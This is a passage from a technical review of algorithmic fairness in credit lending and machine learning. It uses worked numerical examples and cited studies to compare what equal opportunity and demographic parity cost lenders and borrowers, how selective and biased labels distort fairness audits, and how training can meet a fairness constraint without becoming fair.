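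In the four-band example, the same approach would leave the lender with only 46% of its profit, because raising B's true positive rate to match A's 81% would take about 252 extra loans at a loss of 22 each. The effect is larger than in Philadelphia partly because the gap is 24 percentage points rather than 6. The example also has no applicants whose chance of repaying is between 60% and 85%, so even the first extra loan loses a lot of money. Real scores are much more finely graded. A lender that breaks even at 82% loses only 1 on average by lending to somebody with an 81% chance of repaying.

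Small adjustments are therefore disproportionately cheap. Suppose applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly. If the lender lowers its cutoff from 82% to 80%, the extra loans lose 1 each on average. If it lowers the cutoff to 74%, they lose 4 each and there are four times as many, so the total cost is 16 times as high. By the same reasoning, moving the cutoff a third of the way costs roughly a ninth as much as moving it the whole way. This probably explains much of the gap between 0.6% and the earlier study's 7.2%, since the groups in that study were further apart, although the two studies also differ in data and models.

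Meursault and colleagues also argue that a lender could introduce separate cutoffs along with a better model and still earn more than before. On a scale where the better model earns 1,000 without a constraint, it earned just under 995 with the gap closed, while the older type of model earned just under 990 with no constraint. The constraint still costs the lender just over 5 on this scale, because the lender could adopt the better model without it, but introducing the two together might make a lender more willing to accept the constraint. It is unclear whether American law would allow cutoffs that depend on where people live.

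Meursault and colleagues calculated profit as good loans minus four times bad loans, and they say that this does not measure dollars. They used default on any account as the label, so the objection to the 2016 figures applies here too.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, likewise reports a small loss from making a model fairer, this time with data from a single lender. The data covered 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. A standard model approved people in a disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of others, which fails the four-fifths rule. Reweighting the training examples raised that ratio to 0.85. It also lowered the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen borrower who didn't default above a randomly chosen one who did, from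 0.734 to 0.723. A neural network with no fairness adjustment had a higher AUC, 0.792, but a worse approval ratio, 0.58.

I would not put much weight on these results, because the reported figures are inconsistent. A gap of 5.7 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67 together imply that the standard model approved about 17% of one group and 12% of the other. When 85% of people repay, a model that approves so few of them can't reach the 78.5% accuracy that Alcarva reports. Even if the figures were sound, AUC is a poor guide to profit. It measures how well the model ranks all applicants, while a lender's profit depends on the people near its cutoff and on how much a default costs. Alcarva also had to infer group membership from surnames and postcodes.

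However, Moldovan (2022) tested 12 methods of reducing bias in credit scoring and found it difficult to achieve fairness, as measured by five metrics, while preserving accuracy and the lender's potential profit.

In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) examined the returns on 79,251 three-year loans that a large American online platform issued in 2019. A lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same return on every group. This platform earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Coots and colleagues estimated race and gender from names and locations. They also checked whether the lender's attitude to risk or the borrowers' shopping around explained the gaps, and neither did.

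They traced the differences to the platform's risk model, which ignored race and gender as the law requires. They could not see the model, so they rebuilt it from the same data. The rebuilt version underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. A model that used race and gender would have corrected both errors. They estimated that it would also have cut the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

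This concerns average returns on loans already made, so it doesn't measure the cost of a fairness constraint, which changes the loans a lender makes next. It is relevant, though, to the choice of baseline for that cost. The "maximum profit" in the 2016 study is that of a lender that sets a separate cutoff for each race, which an American bank can't simply do. For a bank that is already race-blind, equal opportunity would cost about 6.5% of its current profit. The platform also charged riskier borrowers more, whereas the other estimates treat lending as a yes-or-no decision at a fixed price. A lender that can adjust its interest rates could recover some of a constraint's cost by charging more to the borrowers the constraint was meant to help.

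### What happens to the borrowers

Equal opportunity got more loans to people in lower-income areas in the Philadelphia study, including people who could not repay them. The share of the group who would get a loan and default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%, while the share who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%. These figures don't quite fit the loss the paper reports for the lender. If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, 9.6 extra repaid loans for every 1.8 extra defaults would have made the lender money. It seems safe to say that both shares rose, but how many people gained for each one who was hurt is less certain.

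Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when a constraint leaves a group better off. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after a repaid loan, falls after a default, and stays the same if the bank refuses the loan. The bank approves applicants in order from safest to riskiest. A group's outcome curve plots the average change in score across the whole group against the group's approval rate.

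In their simulations a repaid loan added 75 points and a default took away 150. On average, then, a loan changes the borrower's score by

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if the borrower has more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. With these numbers, group B in the four-band example has the following outcome curve.

| Share of B approved | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|
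| 20% | +12.75 |
| 40% | +21 |
| 70% | +16.5 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 100% | −8.25 |

The curve rises while the bank lends to people who will probably repay, and falls once it reaches the 60% band, where each loan lowers the borrower's score by 15 points on average. Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. A rule does active harm if the group's average score falls, which happens here when the approval rate exceeds 90%. It does relative harm if the group ends up worse off than if the bank had simply maximized profit. A profit-maximizing bank approves 40% of B, so every loan to B beyond that does relative harm.

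A constraint can help borrowers only if the bank refuses some people who would gain from a loan. The invented bank requires an 82% chance of repayment, while borrowers gain on average once their chance exceeds 67%, so only people between those two figures stand to benefit. Group B has nobody in that range. If its third band repaid at 75%, each loan there would cost the bank 7 on average and add nearly 19 points to the borrower's score. Approving 70% of B would then raise the group's average gain from 21 points to almost 27.

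Liu and colleagues assume that a bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs to benefit from it. This is reasonable for lending, because a bank can lose the whole loan and can gain only the interest. A bank that maximizes profit therefore never does active harm, as it lends only to people who are likely to benefit. A fairness constraint removes that protection because it can lead the bank to lend to people who are not likely to benefit.

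In the model, demographic parity also causes levelling down when the two groups are the same size. It cuts A's average gain from about 40 points to 25.5 and leaves B's at 21. The gap between the groups shrinks from about 19 points to 4.5, but nobody in B is better off.

### Which criterion is safer for borrowers

Demographic parity is usually riskier for a disadvantaged group than equal opportunity. It ignores differences in how many people can repay, so it usually requires more loans to that group. Liu and colleagues proved that equal selection rates can lower a group's average score when equal true positive rates would raise it. Their proof covers two groups whose score distributions are identical except that one is shifted down by a fixed amount, and it assumes that the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score. It also assumes that lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's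 own average would benefit that group.

The result holds only for a certain range of group sizes. If the disadvantaged group is small enough, either criterion can do active harm. As when A was nine times larger than B, the bank will not turn away many profitable customers in the large group, so it meets the constraint by lending more to the small one, however risky those loans are.

Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. In one hypothetical case, the disadvantaged group has 100 people, of whom 30 have a 95% chance of repaying and 70 have a 10% chance. In the other group, 50 people have a 95% chance and 50 have a 60% chance. With no constraint, the lender from the four-band example approves the top band in each group, which is 30% of the first group and 50% of the second.

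The lender's true positive rate, by contrast, is higher for the disadvantaged group. Nearly all the good borrowers in that group are in the top band, and the lender approves 80% of them. In the other group, it approves only 61% of good borrowers because many are in the 60% band, which it refuses. The cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity is to refuse about 7 of the 30 people in the disadvantaged group who had been getting loans, each of whom could have expected to gain about 64 points. Demographic parity would leave all 30 loans in place. Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to high inequality within the disadvantaged group, and they conclude that no general rule can determine which criterion is better for borrowers.

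They then ran the model on the credit scores from the 2016 study, including only black and white borrowers and setting the black share of the population at 18%. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as the unconstrained rule did. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the rules lowered that average.

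Demographic parity is safer for borrowers when defaults are more expensive, because the bank is stricter to begin with. If a default loses ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying, compared with 80% when the ratio is four to one. The stricter bank refuses many people who would gain from a loan, so parity can push it to lend to more of them before the extra loans do harm. Parity did harm at the four-to-one ratio because that bank was already lending to most of the people who would benefit.

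The gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 in these simulations are illustrative. The default rates again count default on any account. Default on a new loan is much rarer, so the model probably overstates how many new loans would hurt the borrower. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes no harm from refusal, though a person turned down for a loan may lose a home or a business opportunity, and a credit score doesn't record that loss. Liu and colleagues note that the model can include harm from refusal, and a large enough harm would make extra lending look better.

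### When the lender underestimates a group

The discussion so far has assumed that the lender's scores are right on average. If they are too low for one group, the case for a constraint is stronger. Liu and colleagues showed that a bank that underestimates a group lends too little to it under the unconstrained rule and demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if the errors meet one further condition. The constraints partly correct this by raising lending to the group, and the bank can raise it further before doing harm than it could if its scores were accurate.

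Suppose that the 300 people in B's third band actually repay 85% of the time, while the lender's score predicts 60%. Each loan to them would earn the lender 3 and add about 41 points to the borrower's score, but the lender believes it would lose 22 and hurt the borrower. A constraint that forced the lender to make these loans would both raise profit and help B. The lender's forecast would still show a heavy cost, and as long as the lender refuses these people, it will not see that they repay more often than predicted.

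The platform that Coots and colleagues examined overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. A push towards more lending would therefore be most likely to pay off with women, while extra loans to Black borrowers would do worse than the lender's scores predict. A lender needs to know which of these errors it is making before it can tell what a constraint will do.

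If a lender can predict how a loan will affect the borrower, Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for that effect directly. The bank would decide how much profit it is willing to give up, then choose the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that limit. For B in the original example, that rate is 40%, which the lender was already using. If the third band repaid at 75%, the rate would be 70%, provided the bank could afford it. This approach never compares B with A, so it gives the bank no reason to refuse good applicants in A. But it relies entirely on the prediction, and a bank knows far more about its own losses than about how a loan affects a borrower's life.

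### The conditions behind each cost

It helps to change the four-band example one feature at a time, always letting the lender comply in the cheapest way.

| Version of the example | Kept under equal opportunity | Kept under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with equal groups | 91% | 82% |
| B has as many people in each band as A | 100% | 100% |
| The lender predicts repayment perfectly | 100% | 88% |
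| A default loses 18 instead of 82 | 97% | 96% |
| B repays as often as A, but the score carries no information about people in B | 71% | 75% |

The first condition is a gap in base rates. In the original example, 79.5% of group A and 63% of group B would repay. Such a gap makes demographic parity costly even for a lender that can predict perfectly who will repay. In this example, that lender would refuse good borrowers in group A and lose 12% of its profit.

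Equal opportunity costs the lender nothing if its score predicts repayment perfectly, so any cost comes from errors in the score. The last row of the table shows how large that cost can get. Everybody in B looks the same to the lender, with a 79.5% chance of repaying, just under the 82% it needs. With no constraint, it refuses the whole group, including the 795 people who would have repaid. Under parity, it approves 700 people in B at random. Equal opportunity requires it to approve 81% of the people in B who would repay, and because it can't tell who they are, it has to approve 81% of everyone in B, or about 811 people. Each of these loans loses 2.5 on average, so equal opportunity costs more than parity here. The 2016 study's ranking, with parity costing far more, depends on a gap in base rates. It can reverse when the groups are equally qualified but the lender is bad at judging who will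 repay in one of them.

Borrowers also gain the most in that last case. A loan raises the scores of people with a 79.5% chance of repaying by about 29 points on average, so both constraints help B a lot at the lender's expense.

The cost of either constraint depends partly on how much the lender loses on a false positive, meaning an approved applicant who defaults. When a default costs no more than a good loan earns, the lender already approves the 60% band. Approving or rejecting people near its cutoff then has little effect on its profit, so moving them across the cutoff costs 3% or 4% of that profit. Lending is an extreme case because a single default can cancel the profit from many good loans.

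The remaining condition is that selection can harm the people selected. A constraint can hurt borrowers only because a loan can leave them worse off than a refusal would. Liu and colleagues apply the same model to advertising, where people who see an ad that doesn't interest them may be put off the product, and to college admissions, where a student who is admitted and then struggles may do worse later. The outcome curve falls further when a failed selection does the person more harm. If it does them no harm, the curve never turns down, and extra selections can do no more than lose the decision maker money and take places that other people would have had.

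## Equal opportunity needs trustworthy labels

Demographic parity needs no labels, but equal opportunity depends on who is truly qualified, and a label is usually the only evidence of that. Faults in the labels can therefore distort the measured true positive rates. Labels may also arrive late. Mougan Navarro (2025) notes in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that it is often impossible to compute equal opportunity before a deployed model's predictions take effect.

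Hardt and colleagues advised developers to choose a reliable outcome to predict, and warned that measurements of that outcome could be biased. Loan repayment records are less reliable than they look, because they cover only some applicants and the lender's policies affect what they contain.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

Selective labels are outcomes, such as loan repayment, that are visible only for the selected cases. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that they make the most obvious check for equal opportunity unreliable. If a lender calculates its true positive rate only from the applicants whose outcomes it knows, it leaves out everyone it refused. All the good borrowers in its data are people it approved, so the rate is 100% for both groups and the gap between them is always zero.

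The lender can instead use a second model to predict which of the refused applicants would have repaid, and treat those predictions as labels. This multiplies each group's true positive rate by a factor that Valdrighi and colleagues call κ (kappa). The lender already knows how many approved people repaid, so errors in the predictions affect only its count of all the good borrowers in the group:

measured true positive rate = real true positive rate × κ

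κ = good borrowers in the group / people the lender counts as good borrowers

Let r be the share of the group that the lender refuses, e the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those people, and q the share of the whole group that the lender counts as good. The errors occur only among refused applicants, so the real share of good borrowers is q − r × e. Dividing by q gives

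κ = 1 − r × e/q

If the model underestimates repayment among the refused applicants, e is negative and κ is greater than 1, so the lender looks better than it is.

The invented lender in the first section approved 30 of group 2's 50 good borrowers, or 60%, compared with 80% in group 1. It refused 60 people in group 2, of whom 20 would have repaid. If its model predicts that only 8 of them would have, the lender counts 38 good borrowers instead of 50, so κ is about 1.32 and the measured rate is 30/38, or 79%. Provided the model is right about group 1, the gap of 20 percentage points is measured as about 1. The measured rate depends only on how many of the refused people the model predicts would have repaid, so it would be correct if the model predicted 20, even if they were the wrong 20 people.

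Valdrighi and colleagues tested several methods in a simulated lending market built from the same Federal Reserve credit data as the 2016 study. Three existing fairness methods, which measured the gap only among approved applicants, left real gaps of 30 to 41 points between black and white borrowers, compared with 38 points with no constraint. A new method that estimates the missing labels cut the gap to 3 points, partly by approving riskier applicants whom a lender would normally refuse. The estimates depend on those applicants' outcomes, because a lender has no basis for predicting repayment among people unlike anyone it has approved.

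### Outcomes that depend on the loan

A bank also sets the interest rate, which affects whether the borrower repays (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024, *The Fragility of Fairness*). Suppose 500 people in a group would repay a loan at 8% interest, but only 400 would repay at 15%. A bank that lends to all 500 at 15% will record 100 extra defaults, and can then cite the group's record as a reason to approve fewer of its members. Equal opportunity doesn't protect those 100 people, because borrowers count as qualified only if they would repay on the terms the bank set.

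Fawkes and colleagues looked for three faults in 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods. In 85% of the datasets, outcomes were visible for only part of the population. In 85%, the decision maker's other policies could have affected the outcome, as interest rates affect loan repayment. In 69%, the label was only a stand-in for what the decision maker cared about. COMPAS has this last fault because its records show which defendants the courts convicted of a new offence, and some people reoffend without being caught. Every dataset had at least one fault, and about 60% had all three.

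### What an auditor can still establish

When outcomes are missing, an auditor can still calculate limits on each group's true positive rate. In group 2, the lender approved 30 good borrowers and refused 60 applicants. Any number of those 60 might have repaid, so the rate is between 33% (30 of 90) and 100%. In group 1, the lender approved 64 good borrowers and refused 30 applicants, so the rate is between 68% (64 of 94) and 100%. Group 1's rate could be anywhere from 32 points lower than group 2's to 67 points higher, so the auditor can't tell from these records which group the lender treats worse.

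Much tighter conclusions are possible for demographic parity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops a test of whether a better rule exists than the one in use. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the gap in selection rates, so missing outcomes affect only accuracy. The test assumes that the existing rule was right about everybody whose outcome is missing. If another rule still makes fewer errors in both groups, with no larger gap in selection rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes were.

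This test does not cover equal opportunity, where missing outcomes would make the fairness measure uncertain too. For other measures, including those that depend on labels, the same paper can estimate the trade-off between fairness and accuracy only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded attributes. That assumption fails if loan officers reject applicants for reasons they don't record.

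Fawkes and colleagues use a different approach, sensitivity analysis, to ask how wrong the data would have to be to overturn a result. The analyst describes how the labels could be wrong and sets a limit, such as at most 5% wrong. A program finds the highest and lowest values of the fairness metric consistent with the data and that limit. They tried this on a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on census income data. With up to 5% of labels wrong and up to 5% of the population missing, the real gap could have been the maximum possible.

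That is a worst case, and real errors will seldom fall in such a damaging pattern. Still, across the 14 datasets, demographic parity was the most robust metric and predictive parity was the most fragile. Even demographic parity depends on who is in the data. If a firm's reputation is so bad that few women apply, it can still look fair by hiring the same share of its male and female applicants.

### Where AI labels come from

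In lending, the label is whether the borrower repays, which is known only after the lending decision. Some AI systems also have labels based on later events. Others rely on expert ratings, the preferences of a crowd of raters, or labels generated by another model.

| Source of the label | Who produces it | Can anyone check it? | Can the system under test influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later event, such as a default or a new conviction | Borrowers, courts and others, through what they do and record | Yes, but only where the event had a chance to happen | Yes, by deciding who gets a loan or goes free |
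| Expert rating, such as a manager's review | One specialist or a few | Partly, with a second expert or a later event | Yes, if the expert sees the system's score first |
| Crowd preference, such as which of two answers is better | Many raters | Mostly only against other raters | Yes, if the system writes the answers |
| Verdict of another model | A model that developers train or instruct to judge | On a sample, against people's judgements | Yes, if developers train the system to please that model |

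The borrower and the lender can both verify a default. But nobody can directly measure how good an employee is, so a firm that wants to predict this may use performance reviews instead. Fawkes and colleagues cite evidence that these reviews are often less informative, and too low, for some groups of employees.

People can check a model's judgments against their own, but they make errors too. The lender's second model, which predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid, is also a model acting as a judge. It underestimated how likely one group was to repay, which was enough to hide a 20-point gap.

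### Errors that fall more heavily on one group

Label bias means that errors in the labels fall more heavily on one group. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which human annotators' social stereotypes led to racial or gender biases in their labels. Developers often ask several annotators to label each case and take the majority view, and Singer and colleagues worked out when this helps.

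Suppose each annotator recognises a qualified member of group B 80% of the time, and the annotators make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of three annotators is then right about 90% of the time, and a vote of five about 94%. But if each annotator recognises qualified members of B only 40% of the time, adding annotators makes the labels worse. The majority vote is then right 35% of the time with three annotators, 32% with five and 15% with twenty-five.

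Singer and colleagues proved that the gap in majority labels approaches the gap in the true labels exponentially fast as the crowd grows, provided reliable annotators outweigh the others. If the others were always wrong, annotators who are right 75% of the time would have to make up more than two thirds of the crowd. Annotators also need to err independently. If they all react badly to the same dialect, they will misjudge the same people, and more votes won't help.

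Their remedy is to adjust the final labels to satisfy demographic parity, a criterion they chose because true labels are usually unavailable in this setting. The adjustment can require a different share of votes in each group. These results show how annotators' errors combine, but not how often real annotators misjudge each group.

Models that check labels can also make more errors about some groups than others. Developers sometimes clean a dataset by deleting examples whose labels a model flags as probably wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) tested such a filter on credit data and found that it removed genuine defaults at different rates for different income groups. The test did not cover models that grade chatbot answers, but it shows how an automated check can introduce label bias while appearing to remove errors.

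*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. This hurt equal opportunity much more than having too few members of the group in the training data. With 20% of the group's positive labels changed, leaving the group out of training altogether was better for equal opportunity than including it.

Biased labels also make the damage harder to detect. In experiments with models that outline objects in images, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels and compared the gap between groups measured on them with the real gap. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, raising the corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the real gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. Other kinds of error made the measured gap too large. Checking calibration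 against biased labels doesn't reveal the damage either. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a model stayed calibrated to the biased label while its calibration to the true one got steadily worse.

### How biased labels hide a gap

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom are qualified. Annotators label everybody in A correctly but mark 100 of B's qualified people as unqualified.

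| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and correctly labelled | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, selected | 400 | 320 |
| Qualified but mislabelled | 0 | 100 |
| Of these, selected | 0 | 20 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 | 50 |
| Selected in all | 450 | 390 |
| Measured true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Real true positive rate | 80% | 68% |

An auditor who trusts the labels will find that this rule satisfies equal opportunity exactly. It also nearly satisfies equalized odds, with measured false positive rates of 10% and 11.7%. The only visible sign of a problem is the gap between the selection rates, 45% and 39%.

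Even that sign is easy to misread, because the labels show 50% of A and 40% of B as qualified. With those rates, the earlier formula splits the 6-point selection gap into 6.8 points from base rates, −0.8 from false positive rates, and none from unequal treatment of qualified people. With the true labels, base rates are equal and all 6 points come from unequal treatment of qualified people.

The size of the error in the measured rate follows a simple formula. Let m be the share of a group's qualified people whom annotators mislabel. If the rule selects a share c of the correctly labelled ones and a share w of the wrongly labelled ones, then

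measured rate − real rate = m × (c − w)

For group B this is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 points. If the rule selected the mislabelled people as often as the others, the measured rate would be correct even though a fifth of the labels were wrong. The error therefore depends largely on whether the rule can distinguish the people the annotators misjudged from the others. If annotators marked people down for a career break, for example, a model can learn from their labels to reject applicants with career breaks.

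### When equal opportunity repairs biased labels

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied the favourable case, in which annotators mislabel qualified people in B at random. They also assumed that the best possible rule selects the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate in both, which implies equal base rates.

Suppose group A has 2,000 people and group B has 1,000. The best rule selects half of each group, and 80% of the people it selects are qualified, compared with 20% of those it rejects. Annotators label A correctly but mark a random half of the qualified people in B as unqualified. Of the 500 people in B whom the best rule would select, 400 are qualified but only 200 are labelled as qualified. In B, the best rule conflicts with 350 labels, while rejecting everybody conflicts with 250, so a model trained only to match the labels will reject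 everybody in B.

Equal opportunity prevents this, because to reject everybody in B, the model would also have to reject everybody in A, which would add 600 errors there to avoid 100 in B. The best rule selects 80% of the people with positive labels in each group, so it satisfies the constraint and training chooses it. Blum and Stangl proved that this works no matter how many of B's qualified people are mislabelled, unless all of them are, as long as B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time. If B is too large or the best rule makes too many errors, the trained model may reject everybody in both groups instead. Although fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy, this one makes the model in the example more accurate.

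Equalized odds excludes the best rule here, because the mislabelled people whom that rule selects count as false positives. The rule's measured false positive rate is 20% in A and 40% in B, and equalized odds requires the two rates to be equal. Reweighting the data so that each positive label in B counts three times gives the groups equal shares of positive labels, and training then recovers the best rule.

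Demographic parity would succeed in this example too, because the best rule selects half of each group. Blum and Stangl count it among the inadequate constraints because of a different case, in which qualified people are missing from the data. If half of B's qualified people never appear, a perfect rule selects half of the people recorded in A but only a third of those recorded in B. The rule then fails parity on the data, though it still satisfies equal opportunity.

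*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the recovery result to other constraints, kinds of bias and data. For equal opportunity, the result holds for any data if the best rule is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions.

### When it locks the bias in

The repair can fail when the annotators' errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. In the table above, a fair rule would select 80 of the 100 mislabelled people instead of 20. Its measured true positive rate in B would still be 80%, so both rules pass the equal opportunity test. But the fair rule conflicts with 210 of B's labels, while the unfair rule conflicts with only 150. Training to match the labels therefore favours the unfair rule, and the developer can truthfully report that this rule passed the test.

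Enforcing equal opportunity can also make a fair rule unfair. Suppose the mislabelled people have weaker applications, and the rule selects 360 of the 400 correctly labelled people in B and 40 of the 100 mislabelled ones. B's real true positive rate is 80%, the same as in A, but its measured rate is 90%. A developer might close this gap by selecting fewer people in B. If the correctly labelled and mislabelled people are cut in the same proportion, B's measured rate drops to 80% and its real rate to about 71%.

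A developer therefore needs to know whom the annotators misjudged as well as how often. Many random errors can leave the comparison of true positive rates intact, but a smaller number can distort it if they concern a recognisable kind of person.

### The assumption of equal merit

Demographic parity would reveal the bias in the table, but only because both groups actually have 500 qualified people. The records would be the same if every label were correct and B had only 400 qualified people. Suppose a developer satisfies parity by selecting 60 more of the 100 disputed people. This raises B's actual true positive rate from 68% to 80% if the labels are wrong, but selects 60 more unqualified people if they are right. Critics can fairly say that parity assumes the groups have equal merit instead of measuring it.

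The same objection applies to Blum and Stangl's repair, which assumes equal base rates. They acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. In others, outside evidence supports it. For example, different groups commit some crimes at similar rates but are arrested for them at very different rates.

The selection gap can be informative even if the groups' base rates differ. By the earlier formula, a difference in base rates can't by itself produce a selection gap larger than that difference. If we are confident that the base rates differ by no more than 2 points, we can conclude that at least 4 of the 6 points come from unequal treatment, without relying on the labels.

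A developer can also test the labels directly. If they are wrong in the way the example supposes, 100 of the 600 people in B with negative labels are really qualified. Accurate annotators who don't share the original annotators' bias should then find about 17 mistakes when they relabel a random 100 of the 600, whereas they should find none if the original labels were right. A lender can run a similar test by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it has to pay for the defaults. When the label is a preference between two chatbot answers, there may be no better judge to check it against.

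## How a model in training can meet a constraint without becoming fair

The lender with four bands of applicants had few ways to comply with a constraint, so it was easy to find the cheapest by hand. When a developer trains a model, an algorithm called an optimiser searches a huge number of possible settings for one that scores well. The developer usually states the task as a constrained problem, which *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) writes in a general form:

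minimise loss(w), subject to gap(w) ≤ ε

Here w stands for the model's adjustable numbers, the loss measures its errors on the training data, and ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate between the groups. The gap is in selection rates for demographic parity and in true positive rates for equal opportunity.

A common way to solve the problem is to form its Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable price λ (lambda):

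L(w, λ) = loss(w) + λ × (gap(w) − ε)

Training alternates between changing w to lower L and adjusting λ, which rises if the gap exceeds the tolerance and otherwise falls, though never below zero. As λ rises, leaving the gap open eventually adds more to L than the prediction errors needed to close it would.

Some developers fix λ in advance instead. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a fixed penalty makes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness opaque. Fixed penalties are also unreliable. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) found that a heavier fixed penalty did not always produce a smaller gap on law-school data.

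Neither formula depends on how the gap closes. If several settings of w bring the penalty to zero, training favours the one that adds least to the loss, which may not be one the developer would call fair. Training may also fail to settle on a single model. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) describes training that swung back and forth as the model violated first one constraint and then another, and proposes keeping several models and picking one at random for each decision. If one model has a high true positive rate for black defendants and another has a high rate for white defendants, the mixture can balance the two groups' rates on average, although neither model is fair by itself.

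There are at least six ways to satisfy a constraint while defeating its purpose.

| Route | Open under demographic parity? | Open under equal opportunity? | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting arbitrary members of the disadvantaged group | Yes | Only by selecting many more people | True and false positive rates in each group |
| Levelling down | Yes | Yes | Each group's rates with and without the constraint |
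| Meeting the surrogate constraint but not the criterion | Yes | Yes | The gap in actual decisions |
| Memorising a favoured subset | Yes, but easier routes exist | Yes | Error rates within each group, and on new people |
| Balancing large groups while their subgroups diverge | Yes | Yes | Rates for each subgroup |
| Closing the gap on the training data only | Yes | Yes, and more easily | The gap on new data |

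### Selecting arbitrary people

In the earlier example, groups A and B had 1,000 people each, and the rule selected 560 people in A, including 80% of the qualified. Suppose a new rule treats A the same way but fills B's places by lottery. If it draws 560 people from B, it satisfies demographic parity, but only about 224 of them will be qualified, because 40% of the people in B are qualified.

The loss term gives some protection, because a model that can recognise the qualified people in B makes fewer errors by selecting them. But the loss is usually an average over everyone, so if B makes up 5% of the training data, even very poor decisions about B barely change it.

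Better knowledge would not remove the problem entirely, since even the lender with perfect foresight had to make some decisions it knew were wrong. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count this as a perverse incentive in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*.

A lottery in B can satisfy equal opportunity, but only by selecting many more unqualified people. Drawing 560 people from B at random gives a true positive rate of 56%, below the 80% in A. To reach 80%, the lottery must select 800 people, of whom 480 are unqualified. The original rule reached 80% while selecting only 120 unqualified people, so training strongly favors distinguishing qualified from unqualified people in B if the model can do so. An auditor can detect a lottery by checking whether the true and false positive rates within B are about equal.

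### Levelling down

Lenders could often comply most cheaply by turning away good applicants in the better-off group, and training can lead a model to the same solution. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, started with a face-recognition model that correctly identified 94.1% of men's photographs and 89.5% of women's. They then trained another network to remove gender information from the model's internal description of men's faces. At the strongest setting, the gap fell from 4.6 points to 1.8, but accuracy fell for both groups, to 87.7% for men and 85.9% for women.

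Adjusting a trained model's scores can also meet a constraint without making the model fair. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) applied the method of Hardt and colleagues to a model trained on artificial data. The original model correctly classified 52% of the unqualified people in the minority group and 86% in the majority group. After the adjustment, it correctly classified 48% in both groups.

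Levelling down has also occurred in a deployed system. As part of a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the settlement's compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. Meta can meet those metrics even if the total number of views falls.

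A gap alone can't reveal levelling down, because it doesn't show how high or low each group's rate is. To detect it, an auditor needs each group's rates from a comparable model trained without the constraint. A developer can also rule out levelling down in advance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a baseline, so that no group ends up worse off than it would be with no fairness requirement. That works for loans or content filters, where one approval doesn't prevent another. An employer with ten vacancies can't hire more women without hiring fewer men, so the baseline would block most changes.

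### Satisfying the surrogate

Developers who use gradient-based training usually constrain a smooth surrogate for each group's selection rate, such as its average score. Suppose half of group A scores 0.7 and half scores 0.1, while everybody in group B scores 0.4. Both averages are 0.4, so the model meets the constraint, but a threshold of 0.5 selects half of group A and nobody in group B.

The same can happen under equal opportunity if these are the scores of qualified people only. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) uses average scores as its surrogate and warns that reducing the surrogate penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions.

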